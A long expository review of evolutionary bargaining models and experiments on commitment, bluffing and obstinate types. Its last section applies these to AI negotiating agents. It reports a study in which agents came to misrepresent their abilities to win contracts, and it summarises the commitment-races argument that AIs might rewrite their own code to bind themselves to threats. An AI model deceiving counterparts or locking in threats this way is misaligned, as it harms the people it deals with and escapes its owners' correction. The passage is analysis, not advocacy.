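Fischer, Güth and Pull (2007), in *Evolution in Imperfect Commitment Bargaining*, study a family of games that runs between similar extremes. In the ultimatum game, at one end, one party commits first and takes almost everything. In the game at the other end, both parties commit at once, and the Nash bargaining solution gives them equal shares. A single parameter determines where a game falls between the two. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) reports that in an earlier experiment on these games,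 this parameter was the probability that the second party would see the first party's demand.

Fischer and colleagues model competition between people who neglect commitment power and people who react to it strategically. They work out which disposition is evolutionarily stable in order to judge the idea that participants in experiments overlook commitment power.

Overlooking the first party's commitment power needn't be a handicap for the second party. Suppose the second party sees the first party's demand 40 per cent of the time. A second party who overlooks commitment power claims half whenever it hasn't seen the demand. Demanding 0.8 from such an opponent earns only 0.32 on average, so a first party who knows whom it is facing does better to ask for half, which leaves the second party with 0.5. A strategic second party expects a demand for 0.8 and claims 0.2 even when it hasn't seen the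 demand, so the first party can safely demand 0.8 and the second party gets only 0.2.

### Toughness that shows

Bargainers can also commit themselves without making a fixed demand, by overvaluing what they have. In experiments on the endowment effect, for example, people ask more for an object they own than they would have paid for it. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, show how such a bias can spread. Bargainers in their model differ in how tough or soft they are, and opponents can see this. Opponents adjust to a tough bargainer, which can leave that bargainer better off in real terms. For a certain class of bargaining procedures, the population eventually consists of moderately tough people.

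Suppose a seller has no use for an object that is worth v to the buyer, and every v between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They trade at a price halfway between the values they feel. A seller who feels that the object is worth t raises the price by t/2, but loses every sale to a buyer who values it at less than t. The seller's average profit is

1/4 + t/2 − 3t²/4.

The seller's payoff is largest when the bias t is a third, at 0.33, compared with 0.25 for an unbiased seller. A seller with twice that bias loses so many sales that the advantage disappears.

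All of this depends on buyers seeing the seller's bias. If they can't see it and keep offering v/2, a tough seller turns down some offers and gets nothing in return. Average profit is then 1/4 − t² for t up to 1/2, so any toughness lowers it.

When buyers can be tough too, each side does best to distort its valuation by a quarter if the other does the same. Half of all sales then fall through, even though every sale would have benefited both parties. Each side gets 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 if neither were biased.

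Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, apply the idea to bargaining in which neither side knows the other's true valuation. The bias works by making a threat to walk away more credible. They find that subsidising successful deals, a standard remedy for failed negotiations, can make people tougher. In the simple example too, if the buyer has no bias, giving the buyer a subsidy of 0.3 for completing the purchase raises the seller's most profitable bias from 0.33 to 0.43, because there is more to bargain over.

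### When nobody sees the refusal coming

The ultimatum game separates the effect of a responder rejecting low offers from the effect of the proposer knowing in advance that the responder will do so. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) finds that selection removes all tough behaviour from this game if the proposer doesn't directly observe the responder's commitment.

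Tough responders reject anything below half, while soft ones accept 0.01. If proposers can tell them apart, they offer 0.5 to tough responders and 0.01 to soft ones, so toughness spreads. Otherwise, they must offer both types the same amount, which is 0.01 while tough responders are a small minority. Tough responders reject that offer and get nothing, while soft ones accept it.

If tough responders make up more than about half the population, every proposer offers 0.5 to tough and soft responders alike. Tough responders then earn no more than soft ones, and they earn less whenever a proposer mistakenly offers too little. Ellingsen's fair types are similar, because their refusals also protect people who accept any offer.

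Poulsen reached the opposite result for a two-stage demand game, in which tough behaviour survives and may waste almost all the surplus. Poulsen (2004), in *On efficiency, tie-breaking rules and role allocation procedures in evolutionary bargaining*, adds that the amount of waste depends on the tie-breaking rule, which is how players choose between equally good options. Under some of these rules, all the surplus is wasted as the number of possible demands becomes infinite.

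Ellingsen's payoffs suggest how a finer choice of demands could do this. Suppose the largest demand that leaves the opponent anything is one step less than the whole. In a mixture of greedy and responsive types, everyone then earns 0.18 with steps of 0.1 but about 0.02 with steps of 0.01.

Poulsen also found that some inefficiency arises no matter how players get their roles, as long as two people with the same role sometimes meet. This fits the earlier contrast between one population and two.

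### Committing or only pretending to

If visible commitments win concessions, people have a reason to fake them. Massey examines a union that says it is bound to a higher wage, and a firm that can't be sure whether this is true. The union either commits or bluffs, and the firm either concedes or resists. If the firm resists a real commitment, both sides get nothing, but if it resists a bluff, the union backs down and they keep the existing terms.

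In one of Massey's examples, the existing terms split the surplus equally and the union demands 0.8. The firm discovers a bluff one time in six, and then never concedes. The payoffs, with the union's first, are:

| | Firm concedes | Firm resists |
|---|---|---|
| Union commits | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Union bluffs | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |

There are two equilibria. Either unions commit and firms concede, or unions bluff and firms resist.

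If firms could never tell a bluff from a real commitment, bluffing would do as well as committing against a firm that concedes and better against one that resists. A single resistant firm would then be enough to make every union bluff instead of committing, after which every firm would resist.

For bluffs that firms sometimes discover, Massey uses stochastic stability to choose between the two equilibria. Let w be the union's share under the existing terms, c the share it demands, and λ the probability that the firm discovers a bluff. In large populations of equal size, commitment prevails if

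λ > w/(1 − c + w).

A higher λ helps commitment in two ways. Unions lose more by bluffing when firms would have conceded to a real commitment, and firms risk less by conceding because they catch more bluffs first. Massey concludes that a talent for bluffing is a weakness because it leads opponents to expect a bluff and stand firm.

With the payoffs in the table, commitment would prevail only if firms discovered more than 71 per cent of bluffs. If they discover one in six, commitment is fragile. Unions then do better to bluff if one eleventh of firms mistakenly resist, whereas firms do better to concede only if five ninths of unions mistakenly commit.

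The higher the demand, the larger the share of bluffs that opponents must discover for commitment to prevail. Suppose workers would accept £8 an hour, the firm could pay up to £13, and the current wage is £10. If the union demands £11, commitment can prevail if firms discover more than half of all bluffs. If it demands £12, they must discover more than two thirds.

Massey then lets firms pay to find out whether the union is committed, for example by bribing an insider. In the earlier example, a check costs 0.01. If a twentieth of unions commit by mistake, firms do best by checking, because the small fee lets them avoid a costly clash. As checking spreads, bluffing stops working and commitment becomes the better strategy. Once every union is committed, firms concede without checking, which saves them the fee.

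This route takes fewer mistakes than the route back, so commitment now prevails. Each firm gained at the time by checking, but firms as a group end up with 0.2 instead of 0.5, and none of them checks any more. With these payoffs, the reversal happens whenever a check costs less than about 0.018.

An alternative that unions never use in the long run can have the same effect. Suppose a union can call in an adjudicator who would award it something between w and c. When firms resist, unions do better to go to the adjudicator than to bluff. Once no unions bluff, the first union that commits by mistake makes it worthwhile for firms to concede. In large populations, commitment then prevails however rarely firms discover bluffs.

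In Massey's last variation, the firm always receives inconclusive evidence about whether the union is committed. For one symmetrical pattern of evidence and a large population, commitment prevails when the union asks the firm to give up less than half of its current share. Larger demands are less likely to succeed because the firm needs stronger evidence before it will give up that much.

Massey leaves out any reputation that the union might build over repeated negotiations.

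### When deception evolves too

Models that assume toughness is visible are vulnerable to mimics, who display the signs of a commitment they haven't made. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) therefore lets the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Each type has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

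Heller and Mohlin found that in any stable population, the most sophisticated type must use the whole surplus when it meets its own kind. Otherwise, newcomers could behave exactly like that type towards the incumbents but cooperate better among themselves, so they would earn as much as that type against incumbents and more when they met each other.

Such newcomers could also invade the mixture in which 60 per cent demand 0.8 and 40 per cent are responsive. They would demand 0.8 from every incumbent and earn 0.32 on average, the same as the incumbents, but they would split equally with each other. Ellingsen's greedy types can't do this, so some of the waste in that model comes from assuming that obstinate types don't adjust to their own kind.

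Heller and Mohlin also show that, in most games, every encounter in a stable population must be efficient. If such a game also offers a way to punish deviation, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if a player would gain less by deviating from it than the effective cost of deception. This is the lowest value, across levels of sophistication, of the cost of extra sophistication divided by its chance of fooling the least sophisticated opponents. For example, if extra sophistication costs 0.02 and fools them one time in five, the effective cost is 0.1. An efficient outcome is then stable if a player would gain 0.05 by deviating, but not if the gain is 0.15.

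If the efficient outcome is an equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating, so it is stable however small the payoff penalty for deception. The equal split in a demand game is such an equilibrium. However, these further results cover only games without special coincidences among the payoffs, and the demand game has many. For example, every failed bargain gives both players zero, and every exact division has the same total.

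### How people use a visible commitment

Poulsen and Roos tested directly whether visibility matters. Participants in Copenhagen played a demand game over 100 points for 15 rounds, with a new random partner each round. Player B first chose whether to see player A's demand before answering it, and then A made the demand. Choosing not to look is a commitment, because B can't give way to a demand that B hasn't seen. A learned what B had chosen in one version of the game but not in another.

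| | A's average demand | B's average earnings | Both players' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knows that B will look | 63.3 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| A knows that B won't look | 49.6 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| A doesn't know, and B looks | 59.9 | 33.7 | 80.3 |
| A doesn't know, and B doesn't look | 59.9 | 21.4 | 45.2 |

Refusing to look raised B's earnings by about half when A knew about it and lowered them by about a third when A didn't. B players declined to look 71 per cent of the time when A would know, and 18 per cent of the time otherwise. Fewer than 40 per cent made the profitable commitment in the first round, but more than 85 per cent did towards the end. Poulsen and Roos found that B players were more likely to make the commitment after it had earned them more, which is the kind of learning that evolutionary models assume.

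A players used only part of their own advantage. In theory, an A player who knows that B will look at the demand can ask for at least 99 points, because B would rather have one point than none, but the average demand was 63. This restraint made sense because B players didn't always give way. In a version where B always saw the demand, about 22 per cent of B players refused to settle for the remainder when A demanded 65, and 70 per cent refused when A demanded 80. A demand of 65 therefore earned about 51 points on average, hardly more than an equal split, and a demand of 80 earned only 24.

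Chlass and Miettinen gave the second mover a more aggressive form of commitment. In Jena, 288 students bargained over €12 for 16 rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. A proposer offered a division and a responder set a minimum acceptable share. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. One group played this ordinary ultimatum game. In a second group, the responder could first commit, visibly and irrevocably, to reject anything below a chosen amount. In a third, both players could commit at the same time.

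A responder who can commit should insist on €10, which leaves the proposer no worse off than without a deal, but nobody did. The most common choice was an equal split. The average commitment was about €6.40, an estimate that treats a commitment to €6 as anything from €6 to €6.99.

Chlass and Miettinen conclude that responders were less aggressive than ultimatum-game proposers, who kept about €7.20 on average. But the comparison depends on whether we count the €2 that proposers already had without a deal. Excluding that €2, they asked for only €5.20 of the €10 that agreement would add, less than a responder who insisted on €6. By either measure, both groups took far less than the theory allows.

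By the last round, responders who could commit earned at least €2.30 more than those who couldn't, yet proposers earned about the same in all three groups. The responders' gain came mainly from deals that would otherwise have failed. Compared with the ultimatum game, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit and 26 points more likely when both could.

When both players could commit, proposers did so, usually to half, although in theory they had no reason to. A proposer who waits can see the responder's commitment and offer exactly that amount, while one who commits only risks making incompatible demands. By the end, almost everyone in both roles had committed to €5 or €6. Schelling expected simultaneous commitments to cause breakdowns, but they caused almost none here because both sides had settled on compatible demands.

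A taste for equal shares can't fully explain this, since it should have restrained proposers in the ultimatum game just as much. Chlass and Miettinen favour explanations based on reciprocity or a concern for equal opportunities. On these accounts, people resent opponents who leave them few good options, and will accept a loss to punish them. A commitment to half rules out a greedy offer but still leaves the proposer a fair deal, so the proposer has little reason to retaliate.

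## Hidden obstinate types and those who imitate them

In a one-shot demand game, a greedy bargainer whom nobody recognises wins no concessions. But if the negotiation lasts for weeks, an opponent who refuses every offer starts to look like someone who will never accept one. A flexible bargainer can exploit this by also refusing offers for a while, then giving in if the other side hasn't. Because of this imitation, obstinate bargainers affect many negotiations they take no part in.

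### Myerson's insistent type

The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1991 how much a slight doubt about an opponent can matter. In his model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, and delay makes any deal worth less to both. One is certainly rational, meaning that the player cares only about the size of the share and how soon it arrives. The other is probably rational too, but might be an insistent type, who always demands the same share and never accepts less. As Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain in *Reputational Bargaining*, if both players are patient, the second player gets nearly all of the insistent type's demand, even when delay hurts that player more than the opponent.

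Suppose a seller may be a type that always insists on 0.7. The buyer prefers to settle sooner, so she turns this demand down only if she thinks the seller is fairly likely to accept less soon. Each time the seller holds firm, she has more reason to think he is the insistent type, so there is some latest date by which she gives in. Shortly before that date, she will wait a little longer only if the seller is very likely to back down in the meantime. The same is true of each shorter period that follows. But only a rational seller backs down, so if backing down were likely in every period, the buyer would soon be almost sure that a seller who still held firm was the insistent type. With frequent offers, the buyer must therefore give in almost immediately.

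### When both sides may be obstinate

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) gave both players some chance of being obstinate and allowed for many obstinate types, each with its own demand. At the start, each player announces a demand. Obstinate players announce their own, and rational players choose an obstinate type to imitate and announce its demand. If the demands are incompatible, each player either keeps waiting or accepts the other's offer.

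A rational player could also propose a compromise, but no obstinate type would, so proposing one reveals that the player is rational while the opponent may still be obstinate. As in Myerson's case, the proposer then ends up conceding almost everything the opponent demanded. With frequent offers, proposing a compromise is therefore no better than conceding outright, and the negotiation becomes a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to give in. Abreu and Gul proved that this happens whatever the rules about who makes offers and when, as long as both sides can make them often.

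Suppose player 1 demands a and player 2 demands b, where a + b is more than 1. Player 1 could take 1 − b now, so if player 1's impatience rate is r₁, waiting costs r₁(1 − b) per unit of time. If player 2 gives in, player 1 gets a instead of 1 − b, a gain of a + b − 1. The cost and the expected gain are equal when player 2 concedes at the rate

λ₂ = r₁(1 − b)/(a + b − 1).

In equilibrium, each player concedes at random, at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. If player 2 conceded faster than this, player 1 would always prefer to wait, and if player 2 conceded more slowly, player 1 would give in at once.

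Only rational players concede, so the longer somebody holds out, the more likely they are to be obstinate. Both players must become certain that the other is obstinate at the same moment. If player 2 became certain first, a rational player 2 would concede at that moment. Player 1 would then stop conceding just beforehand to wait for that concession, and would no longer concede at a steady rate. If the concession rates alone would reveal one player as obstinate later than the other, that player concedes with some probability at the start. If they don't concede then, they seem more likely to be obstinate, which allows both players to become certain at the same time.

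### A strike in numbers

Suppose a union and an employer each demand 0.7 of the surplus from a settlement, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being obstinate. During a strike, the value of a settlement falls at a rate of 10 per cent a week for both.

Conceding brings 0.3, so each side loses 0.03 for every week it waits. Winning brings 0.4 more than conceding. Each side is therefore indifferent between conceding and waiting if the other concedes at a rate of 0.03/0.4, or 7.5 per cent a week. Since either side may give in, half of all such strikes end within five weeks. After about 31 weeks, every rational player has conceded and any strike still going will never end. Levin (2006) notes in *Bargaining and Reputation* that the chance of permanent disagreement in a symmetric contest is the square of the chance that one side is obstinate. Here, the chance of permanent disagreement is 1 per cent.

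A rational player earns 0.3 on average, no more than it would earn by conceding on the first day. Together the two sides lose about 40 per cent of the surplus, and nearly all of that loss comes from delay. If each side had only a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, the weekly rate of concession would be the same and rational players would still earn 0.3. Only the time of the last possible settlement would change, to about 61 weeks.

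If the union demands 0.6 instead, the employer gets 0.4 by conceding and gains less by winning, so the union must concede faster to keep the employer indifferent. A union that holds out therefore looks obstinate sooner. The employer takes longer to look obstinate, so it has to concede at the start with probability 1 − z^(1 − λₑ/λᵤ), where z is each side's chance of being obstinate and λₑ and λᵤ are the employer's and the union's concession rates. This probability is 44 per cent. The union then earns 0.43 on average and the employer 0.4, so both do better than when the union demanded 0.7.

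The advantage of a moderate demand grows as obstinate types become rarer, because the contest lasts longer and the difference in rates has longer to build up. If each side is obstinate with probability one in a million, the employer gives in at the start 97 per cent of the time. Abreu and Gul found that delay disappears when obstinate types are very rare and players can imitate a wide enough range of them. The players' shares are then inversely proportional to their impatience. Equally patient players get half each, and a player twice as impatient as the other gets a third.

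These results require players to know how common each obstinate type is and to work out an equilibrium from those frequencies. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a version in which players need not work out an equilibrium and assume only that the opponent's behaviour makes sense under some belief. A player who becomes committed to an announced plan with probability z can then guarantee a share of 1/(1 − ln z) against an uncommitted opponent, which is 0.30 when z is 10 per cent and 0.18 when z is 1 per cent. To do so, the player demands that share at first and raises the demand to make up for any delay.

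They also report a weakness. Suppose some people hold out for a long time but would eventually accept any offer. If such people are more common than truly obstinate ones, opponents have a reason to keep waiting.

Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, notes that field studies of union contracts and online haggling find delay, as the model predicts. But they also find more compromises than a war of attrition would produce, and one side rarely concedes completely.

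### Where the obstinate types come from

Abreu and Gul take obstinate types as given, but other economists have tried to derive them. In one model that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, everyone starts out rational but may become bound to their opening demand after making it. In this model, the two sides open with demands that are only just compatible and agree at once. In another, some people would rather have no deal than accept less than a private minimum, and those with a high minimum behave exactly like obstinate types.

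Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, explain obstinate types by selection. Rational players bear a cost, which may be arbitrarily small, for their more sophisticated behaviour. In a stable population, all types must earn the same average payoff, net of this cost for rational players. Stability also requires that every existing type earn more than the population average if a small group of newcomers arrives.

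Friedman and Singh (2006) independently developed essentially the same concept in *Equilibrium Vengeance* and use it to explain how people who give up some of their own payoff to take revenge can survive alongside people who don't.

A population of only rational players can't be stable. If they split the surplus equally and without delay, a newcomer who always demands half gets the same share and avoids the cost of being rational.

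Greedy obstinacy also lowers a player's payoff surprisingly little. In the strike where both sides demand 0.7, an obstinate player earns 0.2986 on average, only 0.0014 less than a rational one. The two do equally well until the last possible moment for a settlement. A rational player would then take 0.3, which 31 weeks of delay have made nearly worthless, while an obstinate player gets nothing. If being rational itself reduces a player's payoff by more than 0.0014, obstinate players do better and their share of the population grows.

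### Which demands can coexist

Abreu and Sethi's main result is that if a stable population contains an obstinate type who demands α, it must also contain a complementary obstinate type who demands 1 − α. Someone who insists on 0.3 settles at once with an opponent who demands 0.7 but never with one who demands 0.8, and this refusal keeps greedier newcomers out. For any α above a half, a population with just these two obstinate types and some rational players can be stable if the cost of being rational is small enough.

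A simplified version shows how the shares adjust. In it, both players are equally impatient and announce their demands at the same time. Rational players always imitate the greedy type. When two modest players meet, one accepts the other's generous offer, so each gets half on average.

A rational player gets α from a modest opponent and an average of 1 − α from anyone else, as in the strike. A modest player gets a half from a modest opponent and 1 − α from anyone else. If modest players make up a share m of the population, rational players are therefore ahead by m(α − ½) before the cost c. The two earn the same when

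m = c/(α − ½).

Greedy obstinate players do as well as rational ones except when both sides hold out to the end. If z is the obstinate share of those who demand α, this costs them an average of

(1 − m)(1 − α)z^(α/(1 − α)).

Their share of the population adjusts until this loss also equals c. Everyone then earns 1 − α + c. With a cost of 0.01, the population looks like this:

| Greedy demand | Modest obstinate share | Greedy obstinate share | Rational share | Average payoff |
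|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 50% | 3% | 47% | 0.49 |
| 0.55 | 20% | 4% | 76% | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 8% | 82% | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 23% | 72% | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 46% | 51% | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 2% | 90% | 8% | 0.06 |

The table matches two findings in Abreu and Sethi's (2001) working paper. Stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of the whole surplus, and obstinate types are most common at those two extremes.

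At the efficient end, most obstinate players are modest. Someone who insists on 0.48 gets only 0.04 less than someone who gets 0.52, so rational players can recover their cost only if many of their opponents are modest. At the wasteful end, most obstinate players are greedy. Conceding to a demand of 0.95 brings only 0.05, so a player who never concedes loses very little. Greedy obstinate players multiply until they meet each other so often that the ability to concede makes up for its cost.

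A few obstinate players can greatly reduce everyone's payoff. If the greedy demand is 0.7 and the cost falls to 0.0001, only about 3 per cent of the population is obstinate, but everyone earns just 0.30 because the other 97 per cent waste the surplus by imitating them.

In the population where the greedy demand is 0.7 and being rational has a cost of 0.01, a newcomer who insists on 0.8 avoids that cost. But modest players, who make up one in twenty opponents, refuse this demand, so the newcomer fails to get 0.7 from them and loses 0.035 on average. Without modest players, the newcomer would lose only about 0.006 by never conceding, and the demand of 0.8 would spread.

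A newcomer who insists on half fails for a different reason. Rational players start to imitate this demand too, so they gain no more from it than from demanding 0.7. Contests over it also end sooner, while there is still something to gain by conceding. The newcomer therefore loses more than 0.025 by never conceding, which is more than the saving. Abreu and Gul's efficient outcome depended on moderate obstinate types to imitate, and selection can keep those types out.

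### Visible and hidden types compared

In Ellingsen's model, where types are visible and being rational costs nothing, modest types die out and only fair types can stop demands from escalating. With hidden types, rational players don't automatically give way to a greedier demand, because whoever makes it may also be rational. A cost of being rational lets modest types survive, and their refusals stop demands from rising. An entirely fair population can still be stable, but so can populations that waste most of the surplus.

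When types are visible, a cost of 0.01 keeps responsive newcomers out of only the mildest and the most extreme unequal mixtures. When types are hidden, the same cost sustains every population in the table. These populations already include rational players, whose numbers settle at the level where their advantage equals the cost.

### Imitation in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model by planting obstinate types among their participants. Both players first announced a demand. If the demands were incompatible, the players entered a contest in which they could only hold out or give in. In some sessions, participants didn't know whether their opponent was a person or a computer program with a fixed demand. These participants made the program's demand more often than those who always faced people.

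Embrey and colleagues also found participants who opened by asking only for what the program's demand would leave them. These participants resemble the modest types that Abreu and Sethi's theorem requires. But the experimenters decided how common the program was, and participants may have made modest demands just to avoid a long contest, so the result doesn't show that selection would preserve such types. Contrary to the theory, many participants still demanded half. Aggressive demands were also more frequent than predicted, and conflicts lasted longer.

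Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, added the option of walking away. Participants in Oslo and Copenhagen took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10 per cent after each round. In some sessions, each group of eight people also included two programs that always demanded 70 per cent, and everyone knew that they had a one-in-four chance of facing a program. In some sessions, either player could also end the bargaining on their turn, and each would then get a third of the original sum, shrunk at the same rate.

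A third is more than the 30 per cent that the program offers. A rational player who thinks the opponent is obstinate should therefore leave, which means that nobody gains by pretending to be obstinate. The theory predicts that imitation will disappear, and most of it did. After three games of practice, the following shares of participants opened by demanding more than two thirds:

| | No outside option | Outside option |
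|---|---|---|
| Programs present | 45% | 13% |
| No programs | 11% | 10% |

A rational player who can expect the opponent to walk away would not demand more than two thirds. Heggedal and colleagues therefore estimate that 10 to 13 per cent of participants were obstinate unprompted, and that about another third imitated the programs when doing so was to their advantage. The obstinate participants kept making these demands in later games, although opponents regularly rejected them. Without programs or outside options, half of those who opened above two thirds demanded more than two thirds again if the game reached the third round.

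This persistence is some evidence that obstinate people exist outside the models, but it doesn't support Abreu and Sethi's explanation of why such people last. In a stable population, obstinate types earn as much as rational ones, whereas these participants persisted with demands that usually failed. They also played at most ten games, so they had little time to change their behaviour in response to losses.

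The outside option led to faster agreements but didn't raise overall efficiency, because participants used it too often. Some took it even when they were offered more, which Heggedal and colleagues attribute to a dislike of unequal divisions.

When there were no programs, the outside option had almost no effect on aggressive demands, even though about a tenth of the participants were still obstinate. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people imitate obstinate types only when they share a belief about what such types demand. Abreu and Gul assume this shared belief, and the experimenters created it by announcing the program's demand. Without an announcement, participants would have had to learn what obstinate types demand from the few they met.

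## Selection for commitment among AI agents

Some companies now leave bargaining to AI agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses them to agree contracts with thousands of suppliers. These agents run on large language models, which read the other side's messages, write replies and follow written instructions. Schelling's house buyer needed an enforceable bet to become obstinate, but the owner of an AI agent can make it obstinate by telling it never to accept less than 70 per cent, provided that the model obeys. Whether obstinate agents then spread depends on which agents people keep, copy and train.

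### What could play the part of selection

Developers can train a model on its own bargaining results, making behaviour that earned more in one batch of negotiations more likely in the next. The outcome depends on whom the model practises against. If its partner never changes and gives way easily, nothing in the training discourages greedy demands.

Users can also switch to agents that get better deals. Liang and Xu describe Project Deal, an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which employees' agents traded real belongings without human involvement. The more capable agents sold goods for more and bought them for less. If users move to whichever agents earn most on average, the mix of agents should roughly follow the replicator dynamics, but users may also care about other things, such as whether a supplier will deal with them again.

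People may also copy successful instructions. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with arithmetic problems instead of bargaining. Twenty agents ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using rewritten copies of the most profitable survivors' instructions. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In another market, which charged agents for every token (the unit of text a model produces), answers became about half as long and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Nobody told the agents how the market paid them, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

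Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which chance alone decided which agents disappeared and which left copies. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the rewriting itself may favour more careful answers. A bargaining experiment would need the same control, because a model that rewrites instructions might make them firmer or politer regardless of what they had earned. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, all the final instructions descended from a single founder. A population that narrows so quickly could easily lose its fair types by chance.

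Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated donation game for ten generations, and the more successful half of each generation advised the newcomers. Under the same selection rule, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o.

An agent can also revise its own strategy. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for contracts and, after each round, analysed why they had won or lost and proposed a new approach. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

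*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calculates the effects of selection rather than running it on the agents. Three types of agent built on the model Kimi-K2 played games in which each side could read the other's program, and the paper then entered their payoffs into the replicator dynamics. In one game, one type increased its share of the population from almost any starting mix. None of these experiments put obstinate and responsive bargainers into one population and copied them according to their earnings.

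### Where the assumptions are doubtful

Ellingsen's responsive type knows what its opponent will demand. An AI agent's instructions are normally private, and its owner could bluff about them. But many agents run on the same few models, and anyone can hold thousands of practice negotiations with a public model beforehand. Liang and Xu found that the company behind a model helped predict how it would divide a surplus. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. An opponent can learn something from knowing the company, but much less than from knowing the exact demand. In the earlier calculation, a few greedy newcomers could profit only if responsive opponents recognised them more than half the time.

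Adapting to an opponent takes reasoning, which uses tokens. The market that charged for tokens suggests that selection can remove reasoning quickly, even when reasoning improves the answers. The charge would hardly matter in a contract worth millions, but it might in the sale of a used lamp. In Ellingsen's model, even a slight payoff deduction for adapting makes an entirely fair population evolutionarily stable.

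DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, compare players who take a fixed action with players who optimise and may also care about the opponent's payoff. In a single game, if optimising carries any complexity cost, the only evolutionarily stable type is the one that always takes the game's Nash equilibrium action. The proof requires a game with only one equilibrium, so it doesn't cover the demand game.

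A player with fixed behaviour needs a separate action for each game, and every extra action carries a penalty. In simulations with ten players and two games, optimisers took over once the penalty was high enough. When the two games were nearly identical, one action worked for both and players with fixed behaviour won. An agent that negotiates rents, wages and software licences faces very different games, which favours a general method over a list of fixed prices. However, a fixed rule such as "demand half" is also a general method if the agent can work out what half is in each negotiation.

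A buyer's agent rarely knows the lowest price the seller would accept, so it doesn't know the size of the surplus. An obstinate agent must then insist on a price instead of a share of the surplus. As we saw, when the surplus varies enough, selection favours adaptive agents and the greedy agents that exploit them.

The evolutionary models also differ on whether greedy types ever meet. A general-purpose AI model can act for both buyers and sellers, so it may bargain with a copy of itself, as in a single population. If companies use some agents only for buying and others only for selling, an unequal division can last, as it can between any two separate populations.

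### Commitment races

Selection takes many negotiations to have an effect, but agents that can reason about commitment may start making commitments sooner. Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat because giving in is then the better option. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in. In the demand game, it would be responsive towards opponents who have already committed and greedy towards those who haven't.

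Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment. Two agents that, like Schelling's letter writers, have never been in contact can both do this, even if one commits earlier than the other. Kokotajlo worries that the pressure to commit early will make agents bind themselves before they have thought enough.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. The difference between the two standards can be small. If the buyer's utility is x and the seller's is √(1 − x), as in an earlier example, the Nash solution gives the buyer 0.667 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 0.618. A buyer who insists on the Nash solution and a seller who insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution together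 claim 1.049 times the surplus, so they lose all of it because of a disagreement over less than 5 per cent.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect worse from AI than from people, who also make threats and start destructive fights. An AI could bind itself by changing its own code, and others might find that easier to believe than a human promise. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against, and a reputation for bullying may harm them less. One objection is that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for many other bad arguments and therefore be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but wouldn't count on it, and describes the post's claims as weakly held.

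Selection could lead a population of simple agents to behave in much the same way without any of this reasoning. It can also undo bad commitments, since agents that keep losing deals attract few imitators, but it can't do so in a single encounter between two powerful AIs.

### Refusing just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and the risks of AI, argues that a rational agent can accept an unfair demand some of the time instead of always giving in or always fighting. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide and one insists on $6. If the other considers $5 fair, it can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, and committing to it earlier doesn't help. The agent refuses larger demands more often, so it accepts a demand for $8 with a probability below 5/8.

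Refusing only some greedy demands is gentler than the approach of Ellingsen's fair type, which refuses them all. In the dispute between the two standards of fairness, the buyer thinks the seller deserves 0.333, but the seller demands 0.382. The buyer could accept about 93 per cent of the time without making the higher demand profitable. A small disagreement about fairness would then lose a few deals instead of all of them.

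To see how the rule would do under selection, suppose that refusers accept a demand of 0.6 with probability q. Responsive types, who always accept, make up a share c of the population, and everyone else is a refuser. All of them split equally with each other. A greedy newcomer earns 0.6[c + q(1 − c)], which is less than the incumbents' 0.5 only if

c < (0.5 − 0.6q)/(0.6 − 0.6q).

If refusers accept half the time, they prevent greedy bargainers from spreading as long as fewer than two thirds of the population are responsive. If they accept 80 per cent of the time, the limit drops to one sixth.

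Larger demands are harder to keep out. The table shows the share of responsive types at which greed starts to pay, for refusers of different strictness:

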